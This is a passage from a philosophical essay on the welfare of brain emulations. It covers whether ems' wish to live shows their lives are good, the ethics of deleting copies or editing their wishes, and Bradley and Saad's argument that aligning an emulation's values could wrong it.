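Hanson's critics have asked whether ems' wish to be alive is any evidence that their lives are worth living. Someone can want to continue a life that is mostly misery, and some people stay alive for the good they can do while thinking that their own lives are not worth living. One defender answered that the wish to live is some evidence, though imperfect, and that wanting to run faster or to have more copies of oneself would be stronger evidence. A critic then asked what would count as evidence that ems' lives are not worth living. If only minds that want copies multiply, almost every em will want copies, however bad its life is.

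Suppose that half of the people who might upload would have good lives as ems and half would have bad ones, and that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second would want to go on living. Someone who meets a random member of this population and learns that she wants to go on should raise the chance that her life is good from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Now suppose that only those who want to go on allow copying. Every em that anybody meets will then want to go on, whether its life is good or bad, so hearing one say so provides no further evidence that its life is good.

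The 75% figure describes only the first generation, so it supports Hanson less than it seems to. Suppose that the unhappy ems accept slightly lower wages, so that their numbers grow 1% more than those of the happy ems in each round of copying. After 500 rounds, they have grown relative to the happy ems by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and the happy share has fallen from 75% to about 2%. If being happy makes ems 1% better at multiplying instead, the happy share rises to 99.8%. The ems' wish to live is equally strong in both futures. The outcome depends on whether feeling good helps them earn a living, which nobody can find out by asking them whether they want to live.

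Bostrom makes the same kind of argument about the history of life. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would still find themselves on a planet where it had survived. Life's survival on their planet therefore doesn't show that survival is common. Similarly, ems who would rather not exist have few copies, so nobody will hear much from them.

Hanson's defenders can still argue that ems would be happy, but they need other evidence. One pointed out that making miserable workers a little happier today doesn't seem to make them less productive, and that researchers could test mood-lifting treatments much faster on ems than on biological people. Poverty might also bother ems less, because evolution gave humans strong feelings about lack of food but none about lack of processor time. The critic answered that engineers might be able to copy a brain without understanding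 it, and so have no obvious way to improve its mood. And if enjoyment made ems even slightly less productive, competition would tend to remove it.

Another problem is that the upload who agrees to be copied does not live the copy's life. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* observed that egoists who don't identify with their copies might consent with almost no assurance about what happens to the copies. Hanson's contract lawyer at least asks whether the copy's life would be worth living. An upload who never asks would have more copies, and each would inherit its survival instinct and its indifference to other copies.

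What ems say about their lives may not be reliable either. Hanson has suggested, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that visible happiness serves partly to convince our associates that we care about their approval. Caplan replies that social pressure distorts what people say about their choices even more than what they say about their happiness. An em that depends on its employer's good opinion would be under such pressure constantly. It might be more informative to ask whether the em would skip its working hours if the work still got done and nobody knew. Someone who wants to live but would skip nearly every hour of the day is probably not enjoying life, though competition could eventually distort these answers too.

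### Continuing an unhappy life and starting one

Hugo is one of many copies of an accountant. He has 300 days of work ahead of him, and his pleasures minus his suffering come to −1 each day. He wants to live through those days with strength 40, and would be content to stop afterward. A newer program could do his job for less, so his employer is thinking of deleting him today, painlessly and without warning. Suppose that nobody else would gain or lose either way.

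On the simple welfare calculus, deleting Hugo is better by 300 units. With the preference term, letting him continue is worth −300 + 40λ and deleting him is worth −40λ, because deletion frustrates his wish. Continuing is better if 80λ > 300, or λ > 3.75.

If the employer has not yet made this copy but would treat it the same way, it can either create an unhappy life worth −300 + 40λ or create nobody, which is worth 0. Creating the copy is good only if λ is above 7.5. This threshold is twice as high as the one for letting Hugo live, because Hugo already exists and letting him live both gains 40λ and avoids a loss of 40λ. Creating nobody avoids no such loss, since an upload that never exists has no wish to live.

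With λ at 5, for example, letting Hugo continue is worth −100, deleting him is worth −200, and never having created him would have been worth 0, so the employer should not have made him but should now let him live. People reason the same way about children. A couple may have good reason not to conceive a child who would suffer badly, but this gives them no reason to kill an existing child who wants to live. The philosopher David Benatar makes a similar distinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing.

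The two thresholds are equal if frustrated wishes count as zero, as they do in one of the three methods for scoring Ada's wish to live.

| How wishes count | Letting Hugo continue is better than deleting him if | Creating him is better than creating nobody if |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment is a gain and frustration a loss | λ > 3.75 | λ > 7.5 |
| Fulfilment is a gain and frustration counts as zero | λ > 7.5 | λ > 7.5 |
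| Fulfilment counts as zero and frustration is a loss | λ > 7.5 | never |

The last method treats wishes as Fehige does, which is a large advantage in Hanson's economy. Suppose that λ is 5 and that competition raises the strength of the copies' wish to live from 40 to 70 while their days stay just as bad. If fulfilment counts as a gain, the value of creating each copy rises from −300 + 200 = −100 to −300 + 350 = +50. Creating a trillion such copies would then count as a great good, although each would still have 300 bad days and only the wish to live through them would be stronger. If fulfilment counts as zero, each new copy is still worth −300. So a preference view that protects Hugo need not recommend making more people like him, but it does if it treats every fulfilled wish as a benefit to the world.

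Even the lowest threshold in the table is far above 0.125, the threshold for protecting Ada from replacement. If λ is 1, letting Hugo continue is worth −260 and deleting him is worth −40, so deletion scores higher. Many people will find it outrageous to delete him when he has said that he wants to live. They could accept a λ above 3.75 or appeal to his veto. The veto also explains why starting a life differs from continuing one, because an upload has to exist before it can refuse anything.

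We can again separate these explanations by supposing that a power failure destroys Hugo's program painlessly, so that nobody has overruled him. A hedonist will say he was lucky to miss 300 bad days. Others will think he has lost something he wanted, particularly if he was hoping to see how some piece of work turned out. Ada's case is clearer, because losing a happy future is bad for her on either view. Much of the certainty that an employer must not delete Hugo therefore seems to come from his veto, and the value of the wish itself is more open to doubt.

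The amount of time left also matters. With λ at 3, deletion is better when Hugo has 300 days left, but letting him continue is better once fewer than 240 remain, provided his wish to reach the end is still as strong. The employer can't undo the days he has already suffered, so they no longer count against keeping him. An employer who follows the formula would therefore delete Hugo at the beginning but spare him after two months of suffering. As in Cora's loop, the problem comes from counting the wish only once.

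### Wanting without liking

Brain research may help explain how someone could want a life that feels bad to them. Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan suggest that the brain has partly separate systems for pursuing things and for enjoying them. Berridge calls the first "wanting", in quotation marks, and the second "liking". "Wanting" is a pull towards something. A sight, smell or thought can trigger it, and it depends heavily on dopamine. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the thing.

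Researchers measure liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' reward systems, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But when experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the rats still showed the usual signs of liking it. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran faster than ordinary mice to reach a sweet reward, but showed no more sign of liking it.

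Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) went further and made rats pursue something painful. They used light to stimulate a part of the amygdala whenever a rat touched a metal rod that gave it an electric shock. Many of the rats kept coming back to touch the rod, though they were free to stay away. Presumably the shocks still hurt. Addiction can be similar in humans, according to a theory Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993. They argued that repeated drug use makes people "want" a drug more and more even as they enjoy it less.

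These findings weaken the claim that wishes are good evidence of happiness. If a brain can pursue a shock, selection could in principle produce uploads that recoil from deletion but enjoy very little. But no experiment has shown that the wish to live can persist without pleasure in this way, and in humans that wish draws on plans, beliefs and attachments as well as on dopamine. The research also doesn't show that λ is zero, since a preference theorist already accepts that people want things they don't enjoy.

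The preference theorist must say which kind of wanting counts. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense can make a recovering addict reach for a cigarette while he hopes not to smoke it. Few people would say that smoking it makes his life go better just because the pull was strong. A person's considered aims seem more important, and Berridge distinguishes them from "wanting". If 30 of Hugo's 40 units come from the dread he feels whenever he thinks about deletion, and only 10 come from things he aims to do, counting only the 10 raises the threshold for letting him continue from 3.75 to 15. The dread still matters as suffering, but his employer could end it by never mentioning deletion.

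### People who want to live in conditions that others dread

Hugo's −1 a day is a stipulation. In real life, outsiders often judge a life to be worse than the person living it does. One example is people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a brainstem stroke. Many can communicate only by moving their eyes.

Bruno and colleagues (2011) asked 168 members of the French association for people with locked-in syndrome to rate their well-being from −5, for the worst period of their lives, to +5, for the best period before they became locked in. Of the 91 who replied, the researchers excluded 26 because their quality-of-life data were missing. Among the remaining 65, 47 said they were happy (median rating +3) and 18 said they were unhappy (median −4). Only 7% said they wanted euthanasia, though 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their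 hearts stopped.

Most of these people were not like Hugo, because they reported being happy. The unhappy minority resembles him more closely. Even if everyone who wanted euthanasia belonged to that minority, most of its members had not asked for it. But people may not ask to die and still lack a strong wish to live, as the answers about resuscitation suggest. A rating of −4 also means only that someone's life is close to the worst they remember, not that their suffering outweighs their pleasure. Someone who has been fortunate could still have more pleasure than pain at that level.

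The sample is also a serious problem, because the figure of 72% happy is based on 65 of the 168 people the researchers contacted. The share of the whole group who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all the others were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Depressed people may be less likely to fill in a long questionnaire or join an association, and those who needed a relative's help to answer may have hesitated to say they were miserable. Those who had refused treatment and died could not reply. Like the population of ems, the respondents had already passed through a filter that removes people who don't want to go on living, though theirs was much less thorough.

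Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked 414 hospital patients in the United States, all aged 80 or over, how much of a year of life in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. About 31% described their quality of life as fair or poor, yet 41% would not give up any time, and another 28% would give up at most a month. People who knew the patients well tended to guess that they would give up more time than they said. The question was about health, and people in poor health can still be happy, so the answers don't prove that the patients wanted to live through unhappy time. But they show that an outsider should hesitate before deciding that somebody would be better off with less life.

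This reason for caution is weaker for an em such as Hugo, who comes from a line of minds that exist because they agreed to lives like his. Natural selection gave humans an attachment to life too, but nothing selected people who have become locked in for their willingness to live that way. Most of them say they are happy, but their answers could easily have been different.

### Whether only endorsed wishes should count

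A preference theorist could say that Hugo's wish has weight only if he endorses it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) contrasted an addict who is happy to be moved by his craving with one who wishes it did not move him. If Hugo, on reflection, regards his dread of deletion as an affliction, frustrating his wish to go on probably harms him only through whatever suffering that causes. The wish seems to have more authority if he considers his life and approves of wanting to go on.

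Competition can also produce endorsement. An upload that wants to live but regrets wanting to will probably hesitate to copy itself, so uploads without that regret will multiply faster. After enough rounds of copying, most uploads may want to live and approve of wanting to, however good or bad their lives are. Requiring endorsement would exclude Hugo's wish if he were torn about it, but it can't show that an upload's wholehearted wish to live reflects a good life.

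To form an idealised preference, Hugo would have to know what each of the 300 days would feel like, and that his ancestors multiplied because they clung to life. If he then no longer wanted to go on living, there would be a good case for ignoring his actual wish when deciding what is good for him, although his veto might still stand. But an adviser who assumes that any clear-thinking person would reject a life with more suffering than pleasure has taken hedonism for granted instead of working out what Hugo would prefer.

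We also shouldn't dismiss the wish merely because selection produced it. Like everyone else, Ada inherited her wish to live from ancestors who survived partly because they had it. If this origin deprived a wish of value, λ would be zero for all wishes to live, including those of contented people. It matters more whether Hugo's wish responds to anything. If he would want to live just as much with days worth −100, and could give no reason beyond not wanting to stop, his wish looks like the rats' pull towards the rod.

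But Hugo might give a reason for wanting to go on living. Suppose he has spent years on a history of his home town, knows that finishing it will take 300 exhausting days, and would rather endure them than leave it unfinished. He understands what the days will be like, and he would drop the project if they became much worse. He would still want to finish after any fair process of idealisation, and his choice resembles Freud's choice to think in torment. An objective list theorist could say that finishing the history is an achievement and therefore good for him whether or not he wants it. A hedonist has to say that he would be better off if he never finished it.

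## An upload edited to want what it already has

Over many rounds of copying, competition produced Hugo's wish to live. An upload's owner could produce a convenient wish much faster by writing it into the program. Iris's owner keeps her in a walled virtual garden, and she longs to leave and live among other uploads. He can open the gate, or he can replace her longing with an equally strong wish to stay and delete her memory of ever having wanted anything else. If she refuses the edit, her veto binds him, just as Felix's veto bound his operator, but we can't infer from it which outcome would be better for her.

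Suppose that her longing has strength 40 and that she would be equally happy either way. While the gate is shut, her frustrated wish contributes −40λ. Opening the gate turns this into +40λ, a gain of 80λ. Rewriting the wish also gains 80λ, because the garden already gives her what she now wants. If opening the gate lowers the owner's happiness by even one unit, the rewrite scores higher. He can also make the new wish stronger than the old one, and at strength 90 the rewrite gains 130λ.

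A larger λ generally favoured leaving Ada, Felix and Hugo alone. For Iris, it makes no difference when the two wishes are equally strong, and it strengthens the case for editing her when the new wish is stronger. Under Fehige's rule, a fulfilled wish is no better than no wish, which removes the owner's reason to intensify the new wish. But the two options still score the same, since each removes a frustration of 40. Deleting her longing without replacing it would also score the same.

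Hedonism has the same problem. Suppose instead that confinement makes Iris miserable and lowers her happiness by 100 units. The owner could restore those units by opening the gate or by editing her mood so that the garden no longer bothers her. With λ at zero, the two are equally good, and a mood edit that added 200 units would be better than freedom. If he edits only her mood, a preference theorist can object that she still wants to leave. If he edits only her wish and she stays miserable, a hedonist can object. If he edits both, neither has any complaint about how her life is going. An objective list theorist can still object, because liberty could be good for her whatever she feels or wants. Parfit lists manipulation and the loss of liberty among the things such a theory might count as bad for people.

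### Parfit's addictive drug

If we measure how well a life goes by adding up its fulfilled desires, we can improve it by creating desires that are easy to fulfil. In Parfit's example, an acquaintance offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

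You would probably rather not become an addict, and you would regret it afterwards, but only mildly, since the drug does you so little harm. Suppose your wish not to be an addict has strength 40 and each morning's desire has strength 10. Staying clean scores 40, and n mornings of addiction score 10n − 40, so addiction scores higher from the ninth morning on. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug makes your life better in any way. He therefore prefers what he calls a global theory, which counts only preferences about your whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference for a life without the addiction already takes the morning desires into account, so the theory doesn't count them again.

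Parfit's other example is a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the long life lasts long enough, it contains the larger sum of fulfilled desires. He thinks the fifty years would be better for him, and expects he would prefer them whichever life he had.

Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends adding up single desires and rejects both examples. He finds it hard to imagine somebody who badly wants an injection, knows he is getting it, and still wants it while it happens, yet feels no pleasure. If the person does feel pleasure, Heathwood compares the addiction to a taste for morning coffee that a friend introduced him to, and finds it hard to see what is bad about it. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod suggest that a strong pull without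 pleasure is more plausible than Heathwood thinks, though such a pull may not be the kind of desire that matters here.

Against the other example, Heathwood imagines a life twice as long as the fifty superb years and about 95% as good at each moment, then a life twice as long again and slightly less good, and so on. Each life seems better than the one before, but after fifty steps, a year is only about 8% as good as it was at the start. Somebody who prefers the longer life at every step but still prefers the first life to the last has circular preferences. A global preference may therefore need correcting before we can use it to judge which life is better.

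Even if Parfit is right about both examples, a global theory doesn't protect Iris. His drug doesn't change your view of your life as a whole, so you still regret the addiction. Iris's owner does change her view, so that she wants to spend her whole life in the garden, as she already does. Under a global theory, an editor can't make someone's life count as better by adding many small wishes, but can do so by changing what they want from their life as a whole.

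### People who stop wanting what they can't have

A person's wishes can also shrink to fit their circumstances without anyone editing them. Philosophers call a wish that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He argues that adaptive preferences cause two problems for utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's desires. If desires adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the aim would give us no guidance. And satisfying an adapted desire doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Adaptation is usually partial and slow in biological people, but Iris's owner can make it complete in an afternoon.

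In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her examples is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. In Nussbaum's account, Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She eventually left, and went on to spend much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. A policy based on her earlier acceptance would have given her little help.

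But Vasanti never thought the abuse was good. A preference theorist can say that she always wanted it to stop but had no hope that it would, so her wishes never counted in favour of the marriage. This reply doesn't work for Iris, because after the edit she wants to be in the garden and would be sorry to leave.

Feelings adapt as well. Nussbaum begins her discussion with a woman's comment on a doctor who thought the unsanitary conditions in the women's quarters caused the women constant pain. The woman says he was wrong, because neglect doesn't seem unjust to people with low self-regard and so doesn't hurt them. If she is right, a hedonist who looked only for distress could overlook these women as easily as a preference theorist who looked only for complaints.

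### Fourteen stars and a red button

An owner who can edit an upload's preferences can choose ones that are easy to satisfy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) calls these inexpensive preferences. Designers could make a mind want at least fourteen stars to exist, or want somebody to press a particular red button at least once. If satisfying any preference counts as good for the mind that has it, then a mind that cares enough about the fourteen stars has an excellent life, and providing that life takes almost no resources.

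A view that counts only wishes about one's own life excludes Iris's wish about the stars. The owner might try to get round this by making her want to be *somebody who lives in a universe with at least fourteen stars*. Parfit answers this kind of move with an example. When he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. Similarly, rewording a wish about the stars doesn't make it a wish about Iris's life. But the owner can avoid the dispute by making her want to sit under the apple tree every morning, which is plainly about her life and requires almost nothing from him.

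Shulman and Bostrom consider several stricter requirements for a wish to count. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable wishes, such as an obsessive commitment to counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. A mind might also have to want to have the wish (a second-order preference), or be disposed to smile, feel stress or experience joy. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet these requirements. People want love, knowledge, company and achievement, and nobody calls those wishes unreasonable. Virtual reality could easily provide close equivalents, and designers could add any endorsement and emotion the theory required. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this depends on how strictly one defines "reasonable". A definition that excluded easily produced imitations of friendship might exclude some of these minds, but its defenders would have to explain why the imitations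 were not good enough, which is difficult without an objective list.

A wish that is easy to satisfy isn't obviously a bad one to have. People who are delighted by a walk in the park are lucky, and being easy to please doesn't make their lives worse. The owner seems to have wronged Iris by replacing a wish she already had. Under Fehige's rule, adding new wishes about apple trees doesn't count in his favor, but getting rid of her longing does. To avoid that result, we have to change which wishes count.

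### Judging the edit by her old wish

An obvious fix is to measure P against what Iris wanted before the edit. The table compares this with three other ways of counting, assuming that both wishes have strength 40 and nothing else changes.

| Which of her wishes count | Leave her as she is | Open the gate | Rewrite the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she ends up with | −40λ | +40λ | +40λ |
| The one she had before the edit | −40λ | +40λ | −40λ |
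| Both, with fulfilment as a gain | −40λ | +40λ | 0 |
| Both, with fulfilment as zero | −40λ | 0 | −40λ |

If only Iris's old wish to leave the garden counts, editing her to want to stay does her no good. That seems right on the day of the edit, but less so a century later, when she has planted half the garden herself and loves it. On this view, forcing her out would still benefit her, because she once wanted to leave.

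It also gives strange results for ordinary lives, since wishes change even when nobody interferes. A boy who wanted to drive trains and grew up to be a contented nurse would have failed to get what was good for him. Heathwood describes someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he did. If his present desires determine what is good for him, he would be better off with his usual meal, which barely excites him.

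Heathwood tests the same idea with a harder case. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to know and a career that doesn't interest you. You will never see your current friends or family again. But a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, and you will end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you had stayed. Most people with a decent life would not even consider the offer.

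Heathwood would turn it down too, but he thinks the new life would be better for him. He argues that we get contradictory answers if we judge both lives by the desires a person actually has. If you decline, the new life would have been worse for you, and if you accept, it is better than the old one. He concludes that we should judge each life by the desires the person would have while living it. He thinks declining may still be rational, though he doesn't explain why. On his view, rewriting Iris's wish would be just as good for her as opening the gate.

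We can avoid the contradiction by judging everything by what Iris wanted on the day before the edit, because the answer is then the same whatever the owner does. But an owner could make the change in many small steps. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala describes someone who has a bad day and adjusts his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then no longer sounds so bad, so he adjusts it a little more. If we judge each step by his wishes just before it, every step may be acceptable, though he would have refused the whole series at the start. If we judge all the steps by his original wishes, we have to decide how far back to go. For an upload, we might go back to the day of the scan, but then nothing she has learned to want since would count.

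Counting both wishes takes account of what Iris wanted before and what she wants now. If fulfilment is a gain, the owner can still get a higher score by editing her, as long as he makes the new wish stronger than 80. If fulfilment counts as zero, the new wish can't compensate for the old one however strong he makes it, so he has no reason to edit her. If he edits her anyway, keeping her in the garden frustrates the old wish and forcing her out frustrates the new one, so both options score −40λ. That seems a fair description of a harm that nobody can neatly undo. But the same rule would count every outgrown wish as frustrated, including the boy's wish to drive trains. To avoid this, we need to distinguish a wish that somebody outgrew from one that somebody else erased.

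### Where the new wish came from

We could count only wishes that arose in the right way. This would exclude the wish that the owner wrote into Iris's program, but the edit would still gain 40λ, because erasing her longing raises P from −40 to zero. To remove that gain, we would also have to keep counting the erased longing.

It is also hard to say what the right way is. Iris didn't choose her new wish and doesn't know why she has it, but nobody chooses their first language or childhood religion, and most people can't trace their tastes back to what their parents praised. A more promising difference is that her earlier longing responded to something, such as what she had heard about life among other uploads, whereas the edit gave her nothing to think about.

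An owner could get round that as well. He could make a backup of Iris, give her a year of lovely days in the garden and alarming news from outside, and see what she concludes. If she still wants to leave, he restores the backup and tries a different year. Eventually he gets an Iris who has come to love the garden through her own experience and reflection. Her history since the backup could look ordinary, and she has no way to find out that he discarded every Iris who reached the other conclusion.

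If we judged her wishes by the intentions of whoever shaped her, and disqualified every wish instilled for that person's own benefit, we would also disqualify many wishes that people acquired in ordinary families. Parents choose their children's schools, stories and friends in the hope of producing a certain kind of adult. Good parents do this largely for the child's sake and accept that it may not work, but plenty of parents do neither.

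Perhaps some of those wishes deserve it, but the survey study *Adaptive Preferences* suggests that many people would disagree. It asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought that she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to regard her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was. They could be mistaken, and accepting abuse may be the best of her bad options without being good for her. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an adapted wish isn't the person's own.

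### What she would want if she knew everything

Another repair is to count idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if she were better informed. Somebody could tell Iris about the edit, let her spend a month outside the garden, and ask her what she wants. If she loved the garden only because she believed there was nothing beyond the wall, she would change her mind. This test also rules out fewer preferences that come from an ordinary upbringing than the last one did, since many people would keep their main aims after learning where they came from.

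The owner can defeat it by giving Iris a wish that doesn't depend on any belief. Parfit discusses a man, imagined by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead, but he still prefers counting grass. No information will change his mind, because he isn't making a factual mistake. A preference theorist might reply that real people who knew the facts would never want such a thing. Parfit doesn't think this adequately defends a theory that goes wrong in the imagined case. Once editing is possible, the reply may also be false, because an owner could create such a person.

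Henry Sidgwick saw a similar difficulty. According to Parfit, he considered but rejected the idea that a person's good is what they would want if they could foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences. He concluded that it is what they would want if their desires were in harmony with reason. That could exclude Iris's wish for the garden, if she has good reason to want freedom. But that reason, like the child's reason to grow up, fits more naturally on an objective list.

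### Approving of one's own wishes

Requiring Iris to endorse her wish doesn't help either. Hugo's case showed that competition could produce minds that approve of wanting to live, and an editor could produce the same kind of approval directly, just by giving Iris one more wish, to be someone who loves the garden.

Parfit separately objects to ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state. He would also prefer not to have this desire, because the state wouldn't be painful if he didn't mind it. So if unwelcome desires don't count, great pain can't be bad for him, which is absurd. The objection is less serious for a formula that also includes H, because the pain would still count as suffering.

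An endorsement test also has trouble with preferences instilled by upbringing. Heathwood describes someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with a preference against certain innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy. The test would ignore the desire for the pleasures and keep the disapproval, even though the upbringing instilled the disapproval. Heathwood thinks it would be best for this person to lose the disapproval, and next best to enjoy the pleasures in spite of it.

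### An emulation trained to want its work

The fullest discussion of altering an emulation's wishes is in a paper about artificial intelligence, Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, making their goals match human values could easily wrong them. They begin with a brain emulation called Emma, partly because useful emulations aren't imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. The company that makes Emma combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so she doesn't continue any one person's life and isn't an upload in the sense used here.

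The company puts Emma in virtual situations that test what she wants. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It makes unwanted thoughts cause her stress, anxiety or fear until she stops thinking them. Through trial and error, it produces a version of Emma who holds her new values deeply and feels that they are authentically hers. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

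Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing, and argue that it wrongs Emma because it would generally be wrong to do the same to a human. They imagine that she starts to believe humans should not dominate AI systems, and the company deletes that belief. Afterwards she might say how happy she is to file people's taxes for free. They reply that she never freely consented to these conditions, and that the company shaped the attitudes she now expresses.

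One defence is that a mind which truly wants to serve isn't wronged by serving. Bradley and Saad discuss the philosopher Steve Petersen's "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order. Petersen argues it would be permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it a deep desire to dive into the Sun and collect data. It knows why it has this desire and joyfully affirms it, so it would pass any test of endorsement, and it will feel immense pleasure as it dissolves.

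Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers don't know how to give her these values from the start. They have to instil them through long training, so they wrong her before she has the values that are supposed to excuse their treatment of her. Asking for her consent has the same problem, because the training that produces the consent has to begin before she gives it. The point applies even more clearly to Iris, who had a life of her own and wanted to leave the garden before her owner edited her program.

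They also doubt that it is acceptable to make willing servants from scratch. Following Schwitzgebel and Garza, they say that if Sun Probe's mission were trivial enough, its willingness to die for the mission would show a lack of self-respect, and creating Sun Probe would be wrong. Its makers may also wrong it by giving it no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

These arguments concern how people may treat a mind, and Bradley and Saad leave open whether the wrongs come down to suffering, violated autonomy or something else. A hedonist could accept their conclusions, as they could accept a veto. But whether a mind has the opportunity to revise its values may be a better test than whether it endorses them. Emma would fail because she is averse to reflection, whereas many people with ordinary upbringings can question what their parents taught them, and some reject it. Iris would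 pass if she could think critically about the garden, spend time outside it, and change her mind. Her owner could still get around the test by searching through backups for an Iris whose love of the garden would survive any amount of reflection.

The owner would find it harder to satisfy Parfit's composite view by editing Iris's wishes, because on that view it is good to have something worth having while strongly wanting it. After the edit, Iris strongly wants to stay but has no freedom, and strengthening the wish further wouldn't give her any. But the same view implies that freedom would do her little good if somebody pushed her out of the gate while she still wanted to stay.

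## A copy made for one day's work that no longer agrees to be deleted

Iris's owner rewrote her wish, but a wish can also reverse within a day when nobody interferes. Joan, an uploaded architect who hires herself out, agrees that an employer may copy her at eight in the morning to check the drawings for a bridge, then delete the copy at six in the evening. Joan will spend the day on holiday and collect the fee. The copy, Kay, remembers making this agreement and starts work content with it. At two in the afternoon she has an idea for a building of her own and begins to think about what she would do tomorrow. By six she sincerely wants to live, though she was also sincere when she agreed to be deleted.

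### A day's work in Hanson's economy

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects jobs like Kay's to be ordinary. An em makes a copy, which he calls a "spur", at the start of a workday, and by the end of the day the spur has retired or ended. Spurs would do most of the ems' work, often on tasks that take about an hour of their own time. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though nobody would keep what a spur learned.

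Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains how an employer might exploit this. The employer lets one em go on holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works the copies for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work cheerfully. A hospital could keep a surgeon em working forever on one good night's sleep by deleting each copy when it tires and starting a new one from the rested version.

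Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur, a short-lived copy, as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Ems who see it that way would make more spurs, so the attitude could spread whether or not it is correct. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes similar pressures that favour groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, noted that selection might instead produce copies that see deletion as death and accept it, as honeybees die for the hive. A copy's calm about being deleted would therefore be weak evidence about what it loses.

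### Whether Kay would die or only forget a day

Hanson defended the comparison with forgetting in *Is Forgotten Party Death?* (2016). The blog Nintil reconstructs his argument in three cases. In the first, you go to a party and a pill or too much drink wipes out your memory of it, and few people would say that anyone has died. In the second, an em makes a copy that does some work and ends. In the third, which is meant to connect the other two, the original em sleeps in an archive while the copy works. Only one of them is awake at a time, and the em wakes up with no memory of the work, like the partygoer. Hanson reasons that if the forgotten party involves no death, neither does the ending of such a copy.

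Nintil answers that the connecting case is nothing like the party. One brain goes to the party and comes home, whereas the working copy is a second mind that runs beside the first and then stops. Nintil puts some weight on a person keeping the same brain through life, which is awkward for anyone who accepts that Joan survived uploading. But Nintil is surely right that Joan and Kay do not share a consciousness, since Joan felt nothing of what Kay experienced that afternoon.

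The Overcoming Bias reader who mentioned honeybees also had doubts about the pill. After drinking, your brain carries on from whatever state the party left it in, but a pill that matched Kay's deletion would have to return your brain to exactly the state it was in before the party. If you had been in the middle of a sentence at that moment, you would finish it a second time. We have no everyday experience of this, so our relaxed attitude to drunken parties may not extend to it.

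How much Kay loses by being deleted depends on whether Joan's survival counts as Kay's. If it does, Kay loses ten hours, far less than Schwitzgebel's Shriya lost with her five-month-old backup, but otherwise she loses her whole future. In either case, sending Joan a note about the building before six would help, because Joan could then design it. Joan can also finish their other projects and look after their friends. But Kay wants to be there herself, and a note wouldn't satisfy that wish unless Joan's being there is enough.

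The same question affects whether Kay agreed to be deleted. If Joan and Kay are one person in two places, Kay did agree, and she will survive in Joan. If Kay is instead a new person who came into existence at eight with somebody else's memories, she will die at six without having agreed to it, and Joan signed away a life that wasn't hers. The conflict is sharpest if the woman who signed has two successors, each as closely related to her as anyone is to the person they were yesterday. In that case Kay both agreed and will die, and I'll assume this from here on.

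On Hanson's view, deleting the copy is more like forgetting than dying, so less would be at stake, but the conflict would remain. Suppose a woman promises that after a party she will take a pill that erases her memory of it, but she falls in love there and refuses the pill. Forcing her to take it would be wrong, even though nobody would die.

### Which of her wishes to count

Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, gives a simpler example of the difficulty. In January 2010 he wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he comes to hate the idea, and in 2012 somebody forces him to climb it anyway. Does the climb benefit him, and if so, when, given that he stopped wanting it before it happened?

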